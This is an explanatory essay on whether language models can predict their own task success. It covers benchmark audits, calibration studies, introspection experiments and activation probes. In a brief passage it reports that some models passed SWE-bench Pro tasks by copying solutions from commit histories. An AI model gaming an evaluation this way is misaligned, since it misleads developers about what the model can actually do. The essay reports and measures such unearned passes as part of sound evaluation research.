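These success rates depend on the hidden tests, and some of the tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

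The faulty tasks amount to about 82, or 16% of the whole set. In the third experiment, then, a model whose average forecast was up to 16 points above its success rate might not have been overconfident at all. (No one seems to have audited BigCodeBench in the same way. But the problems that every model failed are where faulty tests would collect, and these made up half of the contracts.)

Memory distorts the results in the other direction. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an unstated requirement from a project's release notes. A model that has memorized such material passes more often than it would on new work. If its forecasts stayed the same, it would be more overconfident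 on new work than in the experiment.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

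Faulty tests could explain some, but not all, of the overconfidence in Kaddour and colleagues' results. In the best case for the models, their work was correct on every faulty task but was marked as failing. Adding 30 points to each success rate to account for this gives at most 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. Their average estimates after the work were 73%, 77% and 61%, so all three would still be too high, though Claude's only slightly.

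The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The 100 sampled tasks had the same share of faults as the 731 that OpenAI checked. By chance, a sample of that size could contain anywhere from about 22 to 38 faulty tasks, and with 38, GPT's gap would disappear as well as Claude's.
- Each model failed every faulty task, and its work on every one of them was correct. This is very generous for models that solved about a third of the tasks or fewer.
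- Every pass was deserved.

There is reason to doubt the last two. OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes some whose tests are so lax that incomplete work can pass. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 24% in each review whose tests might reject correct work. This matches the top of the 15% to 24% range that a commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports finding unsolvable after checking the whole set.

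The faulty tasks can't all be impossible, either. OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, so the top model passed at least a third of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may be unearned. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's unearned passes on the benchmark at 4 out of 96. No similar count exists for the three older models, but any unearned passes would lower their true success rates and widen the gaps.

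A more realistic correction assumes that the models did correct work equally often on faulty and sound tasks, but that correct work on faulty tasks was always marked as a failure. The observed success rate is then 70% of the true rate, so dividing it by 0.7 gives the corrected rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
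| Highest possible success rate if 24% of tasks rejected correct work | 59% | 46% | 51% |
| Same, if 30% did | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Same, if 34% did | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| Success rate if 30% did, with equal skill on all tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |

Under the last row's assumptions, the estimates were still 22 to 46 points too high. Faulty tests probably inflated the overconfidence figures, but only an extreme and unlikely pattern of faults could fully account for them. However, the estimates after bug-hunting, 61% for GPT and 47% for Claude, are both within the 30% bound, so they might not have been too high under the most generous assumptions.

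The faults could matter more for the ranking of tasks. When a test rejects correct work, a high forecast for that task counts against the model even if it was reasonable. Suppose that a share *m* of a model's failures were really correct work, with forecasts like those of the tasks it passed. Comparing a pass with one of these is a coin toss, so

measured AUROC = 0.5 · m + true AUROC · (1 − m)

If, in the extreme case, 30 of the 73 jobs counted as failures for Claude were done correctly, its measured AUROC of 0.64 before the work would correspond to a true value of about 0.74. GPT's would rise from 0.62 to 0.72, while Gemini's would reach only 0.55. These are upper-end figures, for the same reasons as before, but the models may be better at predicting which jobs they can finish than these experiments suggest.

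### Newer models

Few published forecasts come from models released since spring 2026. The closest match to these experiments is Suvarna and colleagues' work on terminal tasks, in which GLM-5.2 and two small models estimated their chance of success from the task description alone. Each figure below averages five forecasts per task. The success rates come from up to 32 attempts per task, so they are steadier than rates from a single run. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the harder of the two task sets.

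| Model | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2's forecasts of its success rate were only 13 to 15 percentage points too high, a much smaller error than that of the models on SWE-bench Pro. But GLM-5.2 also failed less often, and a model that rarely fails can't overestimate its success rate by much. On TBLite, GLM-5.2's forecasts implied a 14% failure rate, and it failed 27% of the time. Before the work on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts implied a 30% failure rate against an actual 65%, and Claude Opus 4.5's implied 36% against 73%. All three models predicted about half as many failures as they had.

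Results from the two small models support the idea that success rates vary more than forecasts do. On TBLite, Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks, succeeded 13 points more often than the original, while its average forecast was only 3 points lower. It was less overconfident mostly because it did the tasks better.

In small preliminary studies, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code and, after finishing, to estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and often gave themselves around 80 even when they had done badly. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too highly, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

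Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. These low estimates may reflect a habit of guessing about 85 rather than modesty. The older models tended to give similar estimates for much worse work, and such an estimate is too low when the actual score is near the maximum. When Opus 5 did fail badly, on a rebuild of the PHP programming language, it estimated its score at around 70, but both it and Sol scored 15 or lower.

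Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also collected real forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but of how long a job would take rather than whether it would succeed. The agents mostly finished sooner than they had predicted. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 came closer, forecasting 99 and taking 85, but only because both models predicted about an hour and a half for nearly everything and its jobs happened to last about that long. Letting later models read the documentation and try out the program first didn't consistently improve their time forecasts.

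## Does a good forecast show that the model knows itself?

Most models can predict, at least slightly better than chance, which tasks they will solve and which they will fail. That doesn't show that they know anything about themselves, because some tasks are hard for nearly every AI system. A model that has learned which tasks those are can forecast its own results, just as a teacher can guess which exam questions a student she has never met will get wrong.

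Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt 100 tasks. Both solve 45 and both fail another 45, while A alone solves five and B alone solves the other five. Someone who used B's results to forecast A's would be right about 90 tasks, and the forecasts would have an AUROC of 0.90. Yet the forecasts would use no information specific to A and would be wrong about all ten tasks on which the models differ.

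How a model arrives at a forecast may not matter to someone deciding which tasks to delegate, since a forecast based on general difficulty can still be useful. It matters more when the model is unlike other models. If a new model is the first that can do something, general knowledge of AI systems would suggest that it can't, and a developer who relied on a forecast based on that knowledge would miss the new ability.

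### Taking the model out of the question

One test for self-knowledge is to remove the model from the forecast and see whether accuracy drops. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with six small and mid-size models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model with and without reasoning, making twelve entries. Eight of their nine evaluations measure behavior, such as lying under pressure. The other measures capability using MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

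Each entry answered 20 questions per subject, and Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict its accuracy in each subject. In the basic version, they described the subject to the model and asked how many such questions out of 100 it would answer correctly. In a more informative version, they showed it the exact questions one at a time, asked for its chance of getting each one right, and averaged the answers. They then compared these forecasts with several controls:

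- **Ask about AI in general.** The model gets the same information, but the question is about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the answers are just as accurate, the word "you" added nothing.
- **Ask other models.** Each of the other models forecasts its own results, and the average of their answers serves as the forecast. None of them has any access to the workings of the model in question.
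- **Use other models' measured results.** The forecast for each subject is the other models' average accuracy in it, so nobody asks any model anything.
- **Give an outside analyst the same record.** The model sees its own results in some subjects and predicts the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't one of the twelve entries, does the same from the same record.

Blandfort and Pawar used 34 subjects to choose the settings and kept 23 for the final test. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured results across subjects. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise exactly in line with the results, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

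| Source of the forecast | What it had to go on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the subject | +0.06 |
| The model, about AI in general | Description of the subject | +0.10 |
| The model, about itself | Its results in other subjects | +0.10 |
| Outside analyst | The same results | +0.19 |
| The model, about itself | The exact questions | +0.43 |
| The model, about AI in general | The exact questions | +0.40 |
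| Other models about themselves, averaged | The exact questions | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | No questions to any model | +0.83 |

Seeing the exact questions made most of the difference. Replacing "you" with AI in general made the forecast only 0.03 worse, which could easily be chance with 23 subjects. The outside analyst also forecast better from the model's record than the model did, although neither forecast was good.

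The averaged answers of other models did better still, but this comparison favors them, because averaging cancels out errors that the models don't share. If *k* forecasters each have a correlation of *r* with the results and of *ρ* with one another, and their forecasts vary equally, the correlation of their average with the results is

r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

On average, a single other model's answers had a correlation of +0.40 with a given model's results. Averaging the answers of ten such models would raise that correlation to 0.62 if their answers had a correlation of about 0.35 with one another. So averaging alone could explain why the group predicted the model's results better than the model did.

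The figure of +0.83 also needs careful interpretation, because the other models had answered the same questions. This is like predicting a student's marks from her classmates' marks on the same exam. This method is a good check on claims of self-knowledge, but it can't forecast how a model will do on a task that no model has tried.

### How much was there to know?

Even a perfect forecaster couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because 20 questions measure accuracy only roughly. A model that gets 80% of a subject right in the long run could easily score 70% or 90% on 20 questions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a ceiling *c*, the correlation that a perfect forecaster would achieve despite this noise. If *r* is the correlation with other models' average results, the share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model is at most about

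1 − (r / c)²

For capability, this share was only about 4%. Other models' results already gave a correlation of *r* = 0.83, and the 4% share implies a ceiling of about 0.85, so perfect self-knowledge could have added only about 0.02. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models lack knowledge of their own abilities. The 4% estimate also depends on which models are in the group, and models with more varied training might have differed more.

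The 4% refers only to the pattern of accuracy across subjects. Two models can both score 80% in law while missing different questions, or one can score ten points higher than the other in every subject. Neither difference would affect the correlations, so this test can't show whether the models could predict them.

When both questions came with the exact test material, the question about AI in general gave slightly better forecasts than the question about the model itself (+0.28 against +0.24, averaged over all nine evaluations). Self-knowledge could have helped far more in some of the other evaluations than in this one. But those evaluations concern what models choose to do, and a model could know its abilities without knowing its habits.

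### Whose results do the forecasts match?

Even when a model is asked about AI in general, its own ability may still affect its forecast. A model asked whether a typical AI system could answer a question may partly work out the answer itself, just as a person who finds a quiz question easy may assume that others will too. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this when they showed the six smaller models the questions and asked them to forecast one another's results by name. On the 34 subjects they used for tuning, the forecasts correlated more strongly with the results of the model making the forecast (+0.28) than with those of the model being forecast (+0.21).

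A model that forecasts equally well whether asked about "you" or about AI in general may still have information about itself, since both answers may draw on it. A more revealing test is to compare each model's forecasts about itself with every model's results. If the forecasts contain self-knowledge, they should match that model's own results best.

On the tuning subjects, the capability forecasts correlated more strongly with the model's own results than with other models' results, by 0.17. Before the final test, Blandfort and Pawar predicted that capability would again be one of the evaluations with the largest gap. On the other 23 subjects, however, the gap shrank to 0.03, with correlations of +0.43 for the model's own results and +0.40 for those of other models. On four evaluations, including this one, larger models' forecasts fit smaller models' results about as well as their own.

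### Training changes what the model has to predict

Developers could try to teach self-knowledge to models that lack it. Blandfort and Pawar gave four models further training on records of each model's own bias toward saying yes. They measured this bias by how much more often a model endorsed something when endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". After the training, all four models predicted their own bias much better, including on kinds of question that the training had left out.

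However, the training also changed the bias. It shifted by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 5 in Gemma 4 31B, and the trained Llama's answers partly described the model as it was before training. The same could happen with ability. Suppose a model solves 40% of one kind of task and its developer trains it to say so. If the training also raises its success rate to 50%, its forecast of 40% describes the model before training. The developer would have to measure the trained model again before judging its forecasts, and a second round of training could change its success rate again.

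The models also learned only a narrow skill, and their forecasts of accuracy in the exam subjects didn't consistently improve. In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict details of its next response to a single prompt. The accuracy of these predictions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but Llama's forecasts of its general tendencies hardly improved, with the average correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19.

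### Predicting short outputs

That second kind of training comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which provides some of the best evidence that models can have information about themselves that other models lack. The researchers asked models about short outputs the models hadn't yet produced, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their reply would be.

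Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own outputs and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number of examples. They then tested both on new sets of prompts and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

| Model whose outputs they predicted | Llama's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% even as it was trained on more examples, so the result wasn't simply due to a shortage of examples either.

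In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's outputs by training it on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of correct predictions about itself. On prompts where its old and new outputs differed, its predictions still matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. This suggests that it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about how it behaved before.

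Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its output and then uses the simulation to predict the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs. They did no better than always guessing the most common outcome when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. A programming job with dozens of steps would be much harder to simulate than any of these.

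Predicting an output also differs from predicting success. A model can predict that it would answer "Canberra" without knowing that Canberra is correct, because correctness depends on facts outside the model. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this difference. The closest evidence they cite on ability is the 2022 work on P(IK), which also tested whether models predict their own knowledge better than another model's. They describe its results as mixed but generally positive, though the models it used were far weaker than today's.

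### What would count as privileged access?

The dispute over these results is partly about what an outsider could have worked out. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data couldn't report it. For example, a model's correct statement that it is bad at three-digit multiplication wouldn't count as introspection if its training data included many corrections of its multiplication, because another model trained on that data could draw the same conclusion.

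*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computing or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that she has a fever hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read it too.

Read strictly, this definition might exclude much of what Binder and colleagues found. An outsider who wants to know the second character of Llama's reply can run Llama and look, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more accurate. Song and colleagues still describe the experiment as evidence of privileged access. Forecasts of long jobs are more promising, because a forecast takes one short reply and the job may take hours. A model that forecast such jobs better than an outsider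 using the same amount of computation would meet the definition.

Song and colleagues tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence, whatever the setting was. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence. But none of these judgments beat chance. The software also applies the temperature only after the network has calculated the probability of each word, so the network may have had nothing to detect. Failure on this task is therefore weak evidence about whether models can detect their own abilities.

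Similarity between models could also explain Binder and colleagues' results. If a model forecasts by simulating the output, Llama should predict its own outputs better than GPT-4o does, because GPT-4o processes prompts somewhat differently. A near-copy of Llama might predict Llama's outputs just as well. Binder and colleagues deliberately compared models that behave differently, so they can't rule this out. Their experiment with changed outputs can't rule it out either, because a near-copy of the changed model would have changed in the same way.

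Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends partly on the definition. The forecast would still depend on the model's own workings and would still be more accurate than an unrelated model's. But the model would have no information that its near-copy lacked. A fairer test would compare its forecast with that of the most similar model available, such as one from another training run on nearly the same data.

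### Mixed results in 2026

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether models can predict how an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two parameters. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on such cases, once on each model's own behavior and once on the other's. A model trained on the other's behavior predicted it as well as the other model itself did, so they found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own behavior.

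Earlier results are mixed for a narrower version of the task, in which the edit removes a hint that researchers had planted in the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction, but Binder and colleagues didn't. In predicting whether such a hint would change Llama's answer, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate.

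Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's own explanations were slightly more useful for predicting its judgments than explanations from other models. A model made a judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its judgment about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model's family. Explanations of the same answer by models from other families removed 28% to 33%.

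Models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points over the substitute explanations, and this held in all five families. Some of the advantage might come from hidden reasoning that some models could consult, but the Gemma models had none and still showed it. It might also come from similarity between models in the same family, because Mayne and colleagues took the substitute explanations only from other families. A model from the same family might have explained the judgment equally well. Explaining a judgment is also different from forecasting whether it will be right, so this is indirect evidence about whether a model knows its own abilities.

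### Forecasts that never ask the model

A forecast can be specific to one model without relying on that model's predictions about itself. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes one such method, ADeLe, which a team led by the University of Cambridge published in *Nature* in April 2026. ADeLe rates each task's demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. A model then attempts many of the rated tasks, and its results form an "ability profile" that shows where it succeeds and where it fails. To forecast the model's success on a new task, ADeLe rates the task on the same dimensions and compares the ratings with the profile.

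Suppose two models each pass 70% of a test, but one usually fails when a task needs a long chain of reasoning and the other when it needs rare knowledge. A forecast based only on a task's general difficulty would be the same for both models, but forecasts based on their profiles would differ. A profile can also be used to forecast results on a task that no model has tried, when there are no results from other models to average.

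The Cambridge article reports accurate predictions on unfamiliar tasks but gives no figure, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of the models' own forecasts. If a profile proved more accurate, the main reason to ask the model would be that asking takes less work than running all the tests a profile requires.

Ability profiles also make self-knowledge harder to demonstrate. A model might make good forecasts that are specific to itself because its training data included its own test results, or those of an earlier version. Anyone who had read those results could make similar forecasts.

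### Tasks on which similar models differ

To tell whether a model knows its own abilities or only how hard tasks are in general, researchers need tasks on which similar models get different results. A good place to start would be the BigCodeBench problems that some models solved and others failed, which Barkan and colleagues left out of their contracts.

Finding real differences between two models takes more than one attempt per task. Two identical models that each succeed half the time will get different results on about half of all tasks by luck. But if model A succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts at a task and model B succeeds in four of 20, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Repeated attempts let the tester pick out some tasks that A does much better and some that B does much better.

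Each model then forecasts its own chance of success on every selected task before trying it, and the tester subtracts B's forecast from A's. If the models know how they differ, this difference should be larger on the tasks A does better than on the tasks B does better, and AUROC can measure how well it separates the two groups. Subtracting largely removes the effect of general difficulty, because both forecasts are for the same task. If one model is more confident than the other by a constant amount, the AUROC doesn't change, because every difference shifts equally.

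For example, if A always forecasts 0.9 and B always forecasts 0.7, the difference is 0.2 on every task and the AUROC is 0.5. If B instead forecasts 0.8 on the tasks where it does better than A, the difference is 0.1 on those tasks and still 0.2 on the tasks where A does better, so the AUROC is 1.

A high AUROC would show that the forecasts are specific to each model. To show privileged access as well, the tester would ask A and B to forecast each other's results, and ask an outside analyst to forecast both models' results from their records on earlier tasks. Each model would have to predict its own results better than the other model and the analyst do. The tasks would also have to be new, so that neither model could have learned its results from published text.

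Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tasks already come close to this design. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was trained from, both forecast their success on the same tasks and attempted each task repeatedly. Tmax-9B's average forecast didn't reflect its overall improvement, but its forecasts could still contain some self-knowledge if they rose, or fell less than on other tasks, where the further training had taught it to do the task.

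## Can a better forecast be read from a model's activations, or trained into its answers?

A model's stated forecast may leave out information that the model has already computed. As it reads a question, the model produces thousands of numbers, called activations, before it starts to answer. If the activations differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong, researchers can use them to predict its success without asking it for a forecast. Developers can also try to improve the model's stated forecasts by training it on its record of successes and failures.

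### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, in this case whether the model will succeed. To build one, researchers give the model many questions and record its activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't started its answer. They then let the model answer, grade the answers, and fit the probe to predict the grades from the activations. They test the probe on questions they didn't use for fitting.

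A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, chose the weights in a very simple way. If μ₁ is the average of the activations on questions the model answered correctly and μ₀ is the average on the others, the weights are

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and a new question with activations h gets the score

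(h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) · w / |w|

For example, suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on correct answers and (1, 2) on wrong ones. The weights would be (2, −1) and the midpoint (2, 1.5). A question with activations (2.5, 1.5) would score about 0.45, which puts it on the "correct" side.

The probe doesn't change the model, so it can't affect the ability it predicts. But it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers have released the weights.

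### Trivia, mathematics and code

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tried them on other subjects. They compared the probes with the confidence the models stated and with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, which came from a separate OpenAI model. These are the AUROC values, averaged over the six models:

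| Test questions | Stated confidence | Question text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School math problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On trivia, predictions from the question text alone matched or beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better on most of the new subjects, so it had picked up something more general than which trivia topics a model is good at. It failed on the school math problems, which take several steps. For some of the models, the probe had usually given very low scores to the questions they answered with "I don't know", so it may measure something like the model's confidence.

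The probes' advantage over stated confidence is less impressive than it looks, because several of the AUROC values for stated confidence were almost exactly 0.5, which happens when a model gives nearly every question the same figure. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, varied its stated confidence more on simple arithmetic and reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for its probe.

Probes can do better on mathematics if researchers fit them on mathematics. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They selected questions so that each model got half right. Before the models wrote anything, the probes correctly predicted 60% to 76.4% of outcomes, depending on the model and question set. BERT, which saw only the text, correctly predicted 53.5% to 69.1%. The probes were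 more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, though with 1,000 test questions the smallest differences could be due to chance.

The result on code is stronger. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, which solved 178 on its first attempt. A linear probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that varied in proportion to prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842.

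Di Cicco reports a margin of ±0.008, which measures only how much the result varied over 50 random splits of the same tasks. For new tasks, a standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.035. Even with this wider margin, the probe far outperforms prompt length.

Length is a weak baseline, however, and Di Cicco tested no other. The tasks came in three levels of difficulty. Suppose the levels were equally common and the model solved 80% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, which would match its actual overall success rate of 40%. Predicting success from the level alone would then give an AUROC of 0.82, so the probe might be doing little more than recognizing the level.

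A probe might also be predicting the answer's length. Di Cicco capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and Afzal and colleagues capped them at 512, although Llama's solutions to the olympiad problems averaged about 400. A model that reaches the limit before finishing usually fails, so a probe could score well by identifying problems that need long solutions.

### Longer reasoning weakens the signal

Most of these models answer with little or no extended reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as a model reasons for longer. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings, and counted a math question as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

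| Reasoning | Questions solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, neural-network probe | AUROC, words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model solved more questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning changes how the activations represent success. Their evidence is that a neural network, which can detect more complex patterns, recovered much of the lost accuracy at the high setting.

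But the forecasts based only on the words of the question also got worse, by 0.10 compared with 0.14 for the linear probe. Much of the decline therefore probably comes from the questions the model still fails. Once it can solve nearly everything that looks hard, the remaining failures may have little in common that anyone could spot in advance.

Some of the decline could also be noise. These figures average three sets of questions, one of which had only 30. At the high setting the model solved 93.3% of that set, so a third of the average depends on which two questions it failed.

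A larger set of nearly 3,000 competition problems gives firmer evidence. The researchers predicted what share of five attempts at each problem would succeed. The rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the results fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. This time the neural network did worse than the linear probe, with its correlation falling from 0.44 to 0.11. But on code, the linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

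This pattern makes sense if the outcome depends partly on the reasoning itself. At the end of the prompt, the model hasn't yet made the mistakes or lucky choices that will help determine whether its solution is correct, and longer reasoning leaves room for more of them.

### The model's prospects or the question's difficulty?

The competition problems came with difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could check whether the probes simply measured how hard people find a question. Probes fitted to the human ratings reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for probes fitted to each model's own success rate. A model's activations therefore contain clearer information about how hard students find a problem than about whether the model will solve it.

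Difficulty for people differed from difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B. At every reasoning setting, the probe fitted to the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The model also wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

Human difficulty is therefore not the whole explanation, but difficulty for AI models in general might be. Human ratings and a problem's length or wording don't rule that out, because a language model's activations may represent the question better than any of these.

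*Masked by Consensus* (2026) sets out a more direct test. It divides the information in a model's activations into a public part, which any model could extract, such as the question's subject, and a private part, such as whether this model has recalled the fact it needs. The test trains a probe on model B's activations to predict which questions model A answers correctly. If this probe predicts as well as one trained on A's own activations, the useful information was public.

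The comparison has to run in both directions, as it did when Binder and colleagues had Llama and GPT-4o predict each other's outputs.

The answer matters less to someone who only wants to assign tasks to models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict how likely each of five model configurations was to answer a question correctly, then chose one by weighing that likelihood against cost. On one set of math problems, this method matched the accuracy of the most expensive configuration at about 30% of its cost.

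### Training a model to decide whether to try

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to give better forecasts in their answers. The model reads a question and chooses whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Without special training, every model they tested on math problems, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more questions than it answered correctly.

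To create training labels, the researchers had each model attempt every question five times. In mathematics they used the any-correct rule, so one success in five was enough for the label "solve". In science, where the questions were multiple choice, they used the majority-correct rule. (By the any-correct rule, Qwen3-4B could solve about 82% of the math test questions, but it answered only 69% correctly when it had to handle them all alone.)

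They then compared four ways of training on the labels. Three were supervised: the model learned to reproduce an example reply, which was either the label alone, the label with an explanation the model had written itself, or the label with an explanation from a much larger model. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own explanation and decision and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

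Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can change what the model is learning to predict. Yang and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the test questions again and judged its decisions by the new results.

They scored the decisions by macro F1. For each of the two choices,

F1 = 2 × times the model chose it correctly / (times the model chose it + times it was the right choice)

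and macro F1 is the average of the two. A model that always chooses "solve" gets a zero for "delegate", so it can't score above 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where "ability kept" is the model's accuracy after training as a share of its accuracy before:

| Training | Macro F1, math | Ability kept, math | Macro F1, science | Ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
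| Bare labels | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Labels with its own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Labels with a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Reinforcement learning led to the best decisions in mathematics but only matched the best supervised method in science. It was the only method that preserved the model's ability in both subjects.

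### How training on labels can destroy ability

Training on bare labels made the model much worse at solving problems, which also led it to make wrong decisions about which ones to attempt. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and learns exactly which 80 they are. If the training leaves it able to solve only 11 of them, it will still choose to attempt all 80, and 69 of those choices will be mistakes.

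Yang and colleagues observed this as they trained Qwen3-4B on science. Its decisions came to agree more with the old labels and less with its current results. Someone who compared the decisions only with the old labels would have concluded that the training was working.

The damage probably occurred because the model learned to answer every question with a single word and stopped writing out the steps it needs to solve a problem. That would explain why the losses were much smaller when the training replies included explanations. But the damage varied a lot between models. After training on bare labels, the larger Qwen3-8B kept 89% of its ability in mathematics, while OLMo2-7B kept only 2%. Qwen3-8B also made good decisions, with a macro F1 of 0.76.

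Reinforcement learning is gentler because it rewards or penalizes replies that the model already produces. For each question, the model writes 16 replies, and the training compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

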